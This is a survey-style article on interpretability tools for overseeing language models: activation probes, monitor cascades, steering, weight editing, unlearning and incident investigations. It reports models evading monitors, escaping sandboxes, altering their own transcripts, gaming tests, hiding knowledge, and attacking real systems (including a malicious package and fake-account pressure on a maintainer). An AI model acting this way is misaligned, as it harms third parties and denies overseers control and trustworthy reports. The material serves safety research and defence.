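OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for detecting misconduct by the company's own models in internal use. Activation probes form the first layer. Cases can then pass to a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders.

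### What the probes caught and who measured it

Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detected harmful passages much more often than text monitors did. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions. Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text, detected 72.7%.

Reflection AI ran this comparison itself, and the conditions favoured its probe. The probe was trained on a million passages labelled by the same process as the test set, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt describing the policy. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. It still scored higher on AUC restricted to false-alarm rates up to 10%, so a looser threshold does not fully explain its advantage.

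Most of the gap disappears when the task is deciding whether a session contains any harm. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. On isolated requests, all three text monitors in the study did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. The probe's main strength is locating harm within a long session, which matters if the developer wants to interrupt the model at the right moment.

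The monitor does not always raise an alert in time. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, 1,865 triggered an alert before or during the first harmful passage, 795 only afterward, and 168 not at all.

Even a probe that needs little compute can slow a service down. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared the model's chips reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own chip cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

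Goodfire has built a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model cheats at its task, for instance by copying an answer from memory when told to solve the problem. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction that the company computed from average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The internet texts that activated it most strongly included one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and one about an image model that hid information to cheat at its task.

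That is good evidence that the direction tracks a general idea of gaming a measure, but not that it causes models to cheat. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning had missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data.

Goodfire has also worked on monitoring hacking sessions. Its October 2026 report on production cyber monitors for Kimi K3, which Alfano and colleagues cite, describes building a probe into the software that serves the model. Goodfire did not release that software openly.

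| System | Status | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini probes | Findings informed probes now in production | Google DeepMind, on its own test sets |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Shadow deployment on live traffic | Anthropic |
| Reflection AI's cyber probe | Built into two serving engines and benchmarked | Reflection AI |
| Goodfire's reward-hacking probes | Tested on open models | Goodfire |
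| OpenAI's layered monitoring | In use on internal traffic | OpenAI |

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probe-first cascades as deployed at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, Anthropic's published traffic figures come from the shadow run, and DeepMind's error rates come from test sets rather than live use. Each organisation measured its own monitor.

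### How many alerts are right

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe that detects 93% of harmful exchanges and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones will catch 930 attacks. It will also flag 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless exchanges. Only 930 of its 50,880 alerts are correct:

930 / (930 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%

Blocking every flagged exchange would turn away about 54 innocent users for each attacker. The service could instead send flagged exchanges to a second model, which would have to process about 5% of the traffic, close to the share that Anthropic's probe passed on.

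If the second model confirms 90% of the real attacks it sees and clears 99% of the false alarms, 837 correct alerts and about 500 false ones remain, so 63% are correct. However, 93 attacks that the probe caught now get through. The calculation may also overestimate the second model's accuracy, because exchanges that fooled the probe are probably harder to judge than average.

The 5% figure describes deliberately difficult cases. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on harmless sessions that a monitor could easily mistake for attacks. At the same threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users.

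| False-alarm rate | Stages | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (difficult harmless cases) | Probe only | 930 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 5% | Probe and second model | 837 | 500 | 63% |
| 0.56% (ordinary coding) | Probe only | 930 | 5,594 | 14% |
| 0.56% | Probe and second model | 837 | 56 | 94% |

A real service would fall between these cases, depending on its users. A security company's staff would set off many more false alarms than a group of web developers. Even within Reflection AI's test set, the share of harmless sessions that the probe flagged ranged from 2.5% for synthetic sessions to 19% for sessions from one outside supplier, though the 19% figure is very uncertain.

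A stricter threshold also helps. At Reflection AI's stricter setting, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.09% of the ordinary coding sessions. In the example above, about 47% of its alerts would be correct without a second model. That estimate is based on about three false alarms in the coding sessions, so the true share could be quite different.

Reward hacking is easier to monitor than rare attacks because it is so common. Goodfire found it in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, counting behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests. If half of all runs involve hacking, and a probe detects 93% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 95% of its alerts will be correct. A developer could act on those alerts with little further checking, though the same probe would be nearly useless by itself against rare attacks.

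### Text monitors are losing some of their evidence

Second stages usually read text, and so do most monitors that watch for misconduct by the model itself. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

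凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The earlier models tested could solve problems of about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

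In another test, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. Excluding refusals, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

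These results make a second source of evidence more valuable, but they do not show that probes can provide it, because the sandbox monitor read only actions and the other two tests concerned written reasoning. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether probes will work on models that try to evade monitoring.

A real incident also shows that text monitors can still do a lot. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitor of written reasoning, which was not running, "would have caught the initial relevant activity" more than a day before the break-in.

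Henry nevertheless argues for reading activations as well. The outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts. The evaluator METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. These alterations are a reason to collect evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. But the most direct lesson is that OpenAI should have switched on the monitor it already had.

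### Whether knowing the mechanism would have helped

The teams that built these monitors describe signal-level work, in which they collected labels, trained classifiers and kept what did best on validation data. Alfano and colleagues compared 648 combinations of architecture, layer and training settings, without needing to know what any layer computes. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and improves programs automatically, for part of the design. It produced a probe using only error rates as feedback, with a weighted test error of 2.53%, against 2.64% for the probe that the team selected.

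The probe failed on long inputs because of its averaging formula, so understanding Gemini's mechanisms would not have prevented the failure. Anyone who worked through the formula with a long prompt could have predicted it. The ten-token windows fixed most of the problem without any training on long prompts, so the signal must still have been present in Gemini's activations.

The attacks rewritten as stories are a harder case. Gemini's activations may have contained signs of harm that the probe missed, in which case a better probe would help. Or Gemini may not have represented the requests as harmful at all, leaving little for a probe to detect. Tracing how the model processes such a story might show which explanation is right.

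Trying other probes first would take less work than tracing. A version of the selected probe that pooled its scores differently missed 23% of these attacks rather than 42%, though it flagged about twice as many harmless security questions. The model's activations therefore probably contained at least some of the information needed to detect the attacks. If every probe failed, including ones trained on similar stories, the case for tracing would be stronger.

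Knowing the mechanism might still help with changes that nobody has thought to test, as it would with the digit-counting model. DeepMind found the problem with long inputs because it had built a test set of them, and a team might not think to build one for a new language or kind of task. But the knowledge would have to stay accurate long enough to justify the work. Reflection AI's probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new model needs a new probe, and a circuit traced in the old model might not exist in its replacement.

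## Changing what a model does by steering and editing

A monitor can interrupt a harmful reply, but it doesn't change the model. Developers who want different behaviour usually rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Interpretability adds steering, which doesn't change the model's parameters, and weight editing, which changes a few of them until someone reverses the edit.

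### How to steer

Steering usually begins with pairs of texts that differ in one concept and, ideally, in nothing else. One pair in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's report on its tests of that model, consists of "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researcher runs the model on both, saves the activation at one layer for each, and subtracts. With *n* pairs, the steering vector is the average difference:

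*v* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

Here *h*ᵢ⁺ is the activation on the text with the concept, and *h*ᵢ⁻ is the activation on the text without it. Using many pairs helps cancel accidental differences, such as one text being longer than the other.

While the model answers a new prompt, the researcher adds α*v* to the activation at the chosen layer. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. Suppose a typical activation at that layer has a length of 100 and *v* has a length of 5. With α = 2, steering moves the activation by a tenth of its length. With α = 20, the added vector is as long as the activation, and the later layers receive an activation unlike any they received in training, so the model will probably produce nonsense.

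No formula gives the best layer or strength for steering, so researchers try several of each on prompts they have set aside and look for a setting that changes the model's behaviour while keeping its text coherent.

Practitioners also need a measure of success. For steering towards or against awareness of being tested, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each response alone showed that the model had recognised a test. Such a score covers only what the model writes, so a vector could lower it by making the model stop mentioning tests, even if the model still recognised them.

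Increasing the strength of a steering vector can change its effect instead of amplifying it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These examples show that a practitioner has to test each strength and combination. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that an ordinary difference of averages behaves this way.

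The same vector can also work on some inputs and not others. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, even on familiar data, and that some vectors failed after reasonable changes to the prompt.

Researchers can easily miss the side effects of steering if they measure only fluency and general knowledge. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé also check whether steering preserves behaviours closely related to the one being changed, and whether it still does so when conditions shift. When they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, the models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but became much easier to jailbreak. Without the test under shifted conditions, the steering would have looked successful.

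*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tracks whether steering against bias, harmful output or hallucination also affects other behaviours, such as sycophancy. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes steering vectors taken from the difference between a model and a copy fine-tuned on narrow data. Adding these vectors to a model can cause misbehaviour in areas that the data never covered.

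### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compared steering with simpler ways to get the same result. Each method had to work a given concept, such as baseball, into a model's replies to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and reading fluently (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

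score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a reply that mentions baseball throughout but ignores the question gets no credit. The scores below are averages over two sizes of Gemma 2.

| Method | What it changes | Score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | A small set of added parameters | 0.615 |
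| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction trained for steering | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Activations | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | Activations | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting the concepts, with an average AUC of about 0.94, but their directions were the worst for steering. A practitioner with a good detector can't assume that it will also steer the model well.

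Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underrated SAEs because it relied on feature descriptions written by a language model. They instead labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

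With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B through SAE features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums, though prompting still did better overall. Jørgensen and Hansen had also selected features by measuring their effect on the output, but dropping this causal check made only a modest difference, so the labels mattered more.

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE because AxBench set its list of concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which the dictionary had a well-matched feature. Their result shows that SAE features can steer well when the right one exists and somebody finds it, but it doesn't help a developer whose concept has no such feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

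They also point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train models to follow prompts. This advantage matters for judging what SAEs have learned, but a developer who wants replies about baseball can just ask the model for them.

Some jobs are harder to do with a prompt, such as finding out how a model would act when it doesn't suspect a test. Adding "this is not a test" may well make it suspect one.

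### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against test awareness

Anthropic faced this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In one set of 100 prompts, the model had an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting files that exposed its own misconduct, but it never did. In over 80% of its replies, however, it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so the result might reflect good behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

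To separate them, the team looked for directions linked to test awareness. They compared the model with earlier versions from its own training and found SAE features that had become more active on tests of misalignment. They used four of these in the experiment, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Six more features came from less systematic searches, including one labelled "Living in a simulation or dream". The last four vectors came from contrasting texts, like the pair about fictional and real scenarios.

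The team then suppressed each of the 14 vectors in turn, at every token. They tuned the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without badly degrading the text, and they threw out garbled transcripts.

Every vector reduced how often the model remarked on being tested. Some also led it to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of prompts. For most vectors, the misbehavior rate was zero or between 1 and 5%.

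| Test | Unsteered replies that mention a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The often-quoted figure of 8% is the highest result from 14 attempts on 100 prompts. With eight cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, even before accounting for the fact that the best vector was chosen. The figure is not an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users.

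Anthropic also ran longer scenarios in which another model played the user and probed for bad behaviour. Suppressing some of the vectors made the model behave worse here too, mostly by going along with harmful instructions. In one case, it kept a mine running at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. It did not start pursuing harmful aims unprompted, and it still behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

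An earlier version from the same training run reacted more strongly to the steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that the model's behaviour improved late in training partly because of test awareness and partly for other reasons.

### What the steering measured

Steering strongly enough in any direction might make a model behave badly. To check this, the team steered with ten random SAE features of the same size as the ten chosen ones, and none produced a misaligned action. This is a good control for the chosen features, but a weaker one for the four vectors from contrasting texts, which differed in size from the features and from one another.

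Later work makes this gap look more serious. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model can blackmail somebody. The team's control was a vector taken from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's news summary of the work, this control changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for test awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to remark that it was in a test and to refrain.

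The institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect of test awareness. But a single unrelated vector is not a neutral comparison. A better test is to build many unrelated vectors in the same way and at the same size, and check whether the target vector's effect stands out from theirs. Even then, *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that a control made by randomising the original examples may point partly along the target direction.

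Anthropic considered other explanations. A vector for test awareness might also contain something about ethics, so that suppressing it weakens both. The team thought this unlikely, because neither the contrasting texts nor the features' labels concern right and wrong, but could not rule it out. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the transcript where the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual when the unsteered model misbehaves.

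The team also checked whether the features' activity without steering predicted which replies were misaligned, using 1,000 replies from the earlier version of the model. Among replies that didn't mention a test, it predicted misalignment weakly, though better than chance, so the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour.

The best evidence that steering can reveal a model's behaviour outside a test comes from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026). The researchers trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code more often under evaluation than in deployment. When they steered the model against test awareness, it wrote code under evaluation as it did in deployment. They had built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply have captured the trained habit.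 Adding type hints is much simpler than blackmail, though, and the effect may not carry over.

Results on other models vary. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. For Claude Mythos, by contrast, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing test awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse.

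Researchers did not need to know the mechanism to learn that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was partly a product of the test. Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism, and suggests that recognising a test might only remind the model of its ethical principles. Developers need more realistic tests either way. But to predict behaviour in deployment from the 8%, they would have to know whether steering removed only the recognition of a test or also something that restrains the model with real users.

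### Eight practitioners debug an image model

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use steering to correct CLIP, the image model that had misclassified an apple because of a paper label on it. Seven of the eight had never steered a model before.

They used a web tool that breaks an image's activation into SAE features, ranks the features by their influence on the prediction, and shows example images for each. A slider then rescales a feature's strength *a*:

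*a*′ = *a*(1 + *m*)

At *m* = −1 the feature disappears, and at *m* = 1 it doubles. Each participant had to solve two problems. In one, text in the picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants first studied the features without the slider and then received it.

All eight participants corrected both errors, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. Seven mostly suppressed suspicious features. Only two tried strengthening the right ones, such as features for bananas. The tool may have encouraged suppression, because it listed the features that had contributed most to the wrong answer.

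Before they had the slider, two of the eight participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because they looked plausible and fitted the prediction. Once they had it, six based their trust on seeing the prediction change when they changed a feature. Three participants attached conditions to their trust. One wanted results on a full test set, and another said that medical use would be "too uncertain for me" without evidence of robustness. Most found the example images useful, but half complained that the written descriptions were confusing.

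Three participants worried that changing one feature would disturb others, and two worried that pushing a feature too hard would damage the model overall. Three stressed that correcting one image does not show that the correction works on others. One participant suggested displaying a global score beside the slider so that users could see how much a local repair harms the rest of the model.

Only one of the eight participants correctly understood what the slider did. Others thought it adjusted the model's weights or fine-tuned the model. Another participant fixed the text problem in four tries without working out what was wrong or which feature was responsible. People can evidently repair a single prediction with very little understanding of the model or even of the tool.

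This was an easy test, however, because Labarta and colleagues chose errors with visible causes. One participant asked for a case where they "genuinely could not figure it out on their own". Participants also received the slider after studying the problem, so some of the change in their reasoning may come from practice. The study did not test whether they could repair a fault with a hidden cause and keep it repaired on new images.

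### Is anyone shipping steered models?

There is little public evidence of steering in products, and considerably more of probes. In May 2024, as a demonstration lasting about a day, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up so far that the model mentioned the bridge in almost any conversation. Later that year, Goodfire began offering developers feature steering of open Llama models through a service called Ember. No major developer appears to have said that it steers the activations of its main commercial model for ordinary users.

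Two research methods come closer to what a product would need. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for directions in a model's activations that track character traits. Given a short description of a trait, a language model writes one set of instructions that encourage it and another that discourage it. The trait's vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations when it replies under each set. The researchers found vectors for malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts in two open models with seven to eight billion parameters.

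Subtracting a persona vector from a finished model reduced the trait, but could also lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning lowered the score less. If the training data encourage flattery, the added vector already pushes the model towards flattery, so training builds less of it into the parameters. The developer then removes the vector before release, so the public never uses a steered model and outsiders would have no way to tell that the method was used.

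The other method, activation capping, intervenes only when an activation strays too far. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, collected activations while three open models played a few hundred characters. They found a direction that separates a model's usual helpful manner from other personas, such as ghosts and mystics. If *v* is that direction, with a length of 1, and τ is a lower limit taken from normal conversations, then

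if *v* · *h* < τ, replace *h* with *h* + (τ − *v* · *h*)*v*

With a lower limit of 4, capping raises an activation of 1 to 4 and leaves an activation of 6 unchanged. Capping cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by roughly half or more, with little effect on measured abilities. It is a more plausible candidate for a product than ordinary steering because it usually does nothing, while ordinary steering pushes on every token whether or not anything is wrong. Capping still requires only a signal and a record of its normal range.

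### From steering to editing weights

Steering and weight editing can be equivalent. In autumn 2026, a blog post that drew wide attention reported that GPT-6 Astra had made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics by rewriting some of its weights without training. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was a form of steering.

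Astra had noticed that the small model often got stuck repeating itself. It wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction *d* for repetition, and built that direction into the weights. Such an edit replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *ds*ᵀ. For any input *x* to that matrix,

(*W* + *ds*ᵀ)*x* = *Wx* + (*s* · *x*)*d*

The right-hand side is the old output plus a push along *d*, and *s* sets the strength of the push for that input. Wang and colleagues improved the result further by training *s*. The repair required a signal and a diagnosis based on the model's text, but it did not require knowing how the model does mathematics or why it loops.

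### How ROME rewrites a fact

Researchers have hoped for more precise edits that correct a single error and change nothing else. Orgad and colleagues call such edits one of interpretability's most actionable results, though "not yet fully practical". The best-known method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

ROME came out of an experiment to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". Meng and colleagues added noise to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored the original activations one layer and one token at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered, which is a version of activation patching. Across 1,000 facts, restoring the middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the subject helped most.

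They concluded that these MLPs act as a memory. One of an MLP's weight matrices, *W*, receives a list of numbers that identifies the subject, called a key (*k*), and returns a list that carries facts about it, called a value. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method takes these steps:

1. Run the model on several texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the keys, which gives *k*\*.
2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is, while changing as little as possible of what else it represents about the tower.
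3. Change *W* so that it returns *v*\* for *k*\* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*\*

*C* summarises which keys usually occur together in ordinary text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes in proportion to *u*ᵀ*k*, which should be small for unrelated subjects. Like Astra's edit, the formula adds a single direction whose strength depends on the input.

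After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on about 96% of rephrased questions in a large set of invented facts. It still gave the right answer for about 75% of similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, compared with 78% before editing. After plain fine-tuning on the new fact, the model preferred the new answer on 88% of rephrased questions but gave the right answer for only 40% of the similar subjects.

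A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also change their mind about which country it is in and how to get there from Berlin. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that ROME and other editing methods often failed to update these related facts. ROME changes what the model retrieves for one subject, which is much narrower than changing the model's knowledge. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

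### The best place to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If the experiment with noise finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers where restoring the activation helps most.

Tracing results did little to predict where edits would succeed. The researchers edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little effect. For the editing method ROME, knowing only which layer had been edited explained about 95% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this by about a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers also tried tasks closer to the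 original tracing experiment, such as making the model give its usual answer despite noise added to its input. In the most favourable version, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation.

The two experiments measure different things. Restoring an activation shows that information about the Space Needle passes through that point on its way to the answer. An edit succeeds if later layers use what it writes, and this can happen even at a layer that contributed little to the original answer.

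More recent work suggests that a fact isn't stored in a single place. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

Hase and colleagues varied the layer being edited, so their result does not show that the rest of ROME was useless. ROME's edit formula came from the idea that MLPs match keys to values, and it did much better than plain fine-tuning at leaving similar facts unchanged. A rough idea of how the mechanism works therefore helped in designing the method, even though mapping where it operates did not help in choosing which layer to edit.

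### Removing knowledge for good

Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model, has to meet a higher standard. Getting the model to stop giving an answer is not enough, because someone may try to recover it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice of where to edit does matter, provided that researchers target the parts that retrieve the fact. Methods like the noise experiment find any part that affects the output, including parts that only pass on or express an answer after the model has retrieved it. According to earlier work on how models recall which sport an athlete plays, certain MLPs look up the sport when the model reads the athlete's name, and later parts extract it. Guo and colleagues used this account to restrict the training that removes or changes a fact to those MLPs.

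Editing the parts of a model chosen by understanding the mechanism had several advantages over editing the parts with the most influence on the output. The change held up better when the question took another form, such as multiple choice, the old facts were harder to restore by retraining, and there were fewer side effects. The tests used facts about athletes' sports and invented facts like those used to test ROME, and the comparisons included simple methods such as training the whole model. These results are probably the best evidence so far that knowing a mechanism improves control over a model.

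This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found. They tested whether an edit made the model give a new answer, and edits in many places can do that. If the model still looks up the old answer and a later layer merely overrides it, rewording the question or retraining the model a little may bring the old answer back.

Something like this appears to happen often. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that some of these models scored close to 25% on a multiple-choice test, which is what guessing would produce. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the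 questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Inside the models, they found that unlearning had hidden the answers in two ways. With some methods, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity acted like a trigger that scrambled the model's processing. With others, the answer formed in the middle layers and the last layers suppressed it. Four methods in this second group had increased the activity of neurons that are active on all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

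The hidden knowledge was sometimes very easy to recover. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. For two other methods, deleting one direction from the activations raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Researchers could discover that the models still held the knowledge without examining their internals. Comparing the probabilities of full answers was enough, and Deeb and Roger had shown much the same in 2024 by retraining unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others that could not be inferred from those. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The internal work added an explanation of how each method hides the answers, from which a developer can learn what a better method has to avoid and what an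 attacker with access to the weights would try.

An athlete's sport is a convenient fact to remove from a model because the model looks it up from the athlete's name. But the ability to break into a computer draws on general knowledge of programming and networks that a developer wants to keep, and there may be no separate lookup to edit.

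## Finding out why a language model misbehaved

Steering and editing help only someone who knows what to change. After a model has done something harmful, its developer often doesn't know, because several different faults could have produced the same behavior. Finding root causes is now one focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, and investigators had some serious cases to work on in 2026.

### The steps of an investigation

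An investigation can go through these steps, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. Read the transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, and find the points where it could have acted differently.
2. Write down rival explanations and what each one predicts.
3. Replay the episode from one of those points with a single circumstance changed, and compare the results with unchanged replays.
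4. Read the model's activations for anything the text leaves out.
5. Alter the activations to test whether a signal from step 4 affects the behaviour.
6. Look for the origin of the behaviour in the training data or the training rewards.
7. Fix the problem, then retest the model on the original situation and on new ones.

Investigators who consider only one explanation can easily collect evidence that fits rival explanations just as well. They also need to replay each version of the scenario many times, because a model may act differently each time it runs, and a single replay of each version would show almost nothing. If the model misbehaves in 45 of 100 unchanged replays and in 44 of 100 replays with an added warning, the warning probably made little difference.

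Anyone who can run the model and see its reasoning can take the first three steps. Reading and altering activations requires access to the internals, and step 6 requires the developer's training records, so outside investigators often have to stop early.

### Models that attacked real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers four incidents. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

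Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and later entered a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, broke into strangers' systems nearby, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name almost matched that of the fictional company. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

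The UK's AISI also had an incident in July 2026, during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. On 23 October, Anthropic published its investigation of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and AISI published its own, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

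The main conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Conclusion | Investigation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs of AISI's test | Anthropic, October | Transcripts |
| Mythos 5 dismissed signs of reality that it could recognise | Anthropic, September | Transcripts, and questions to separate copies of the model |
| Mythos 5's bad arguments all favoured the conclusion that its target was simulated | AISI | Answers to direct questions |
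| Better evidence of reality changed what Mythos 5 stated more than what it did | Anthropic, September; AISI | Replays |
| Opus 4.7 attacked because it assumed it had permission | Anthropic, September | Answers and replays |
| Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it did not write down | Anthropic, September | Activations, read but not altered |

### What the transcripts could settle
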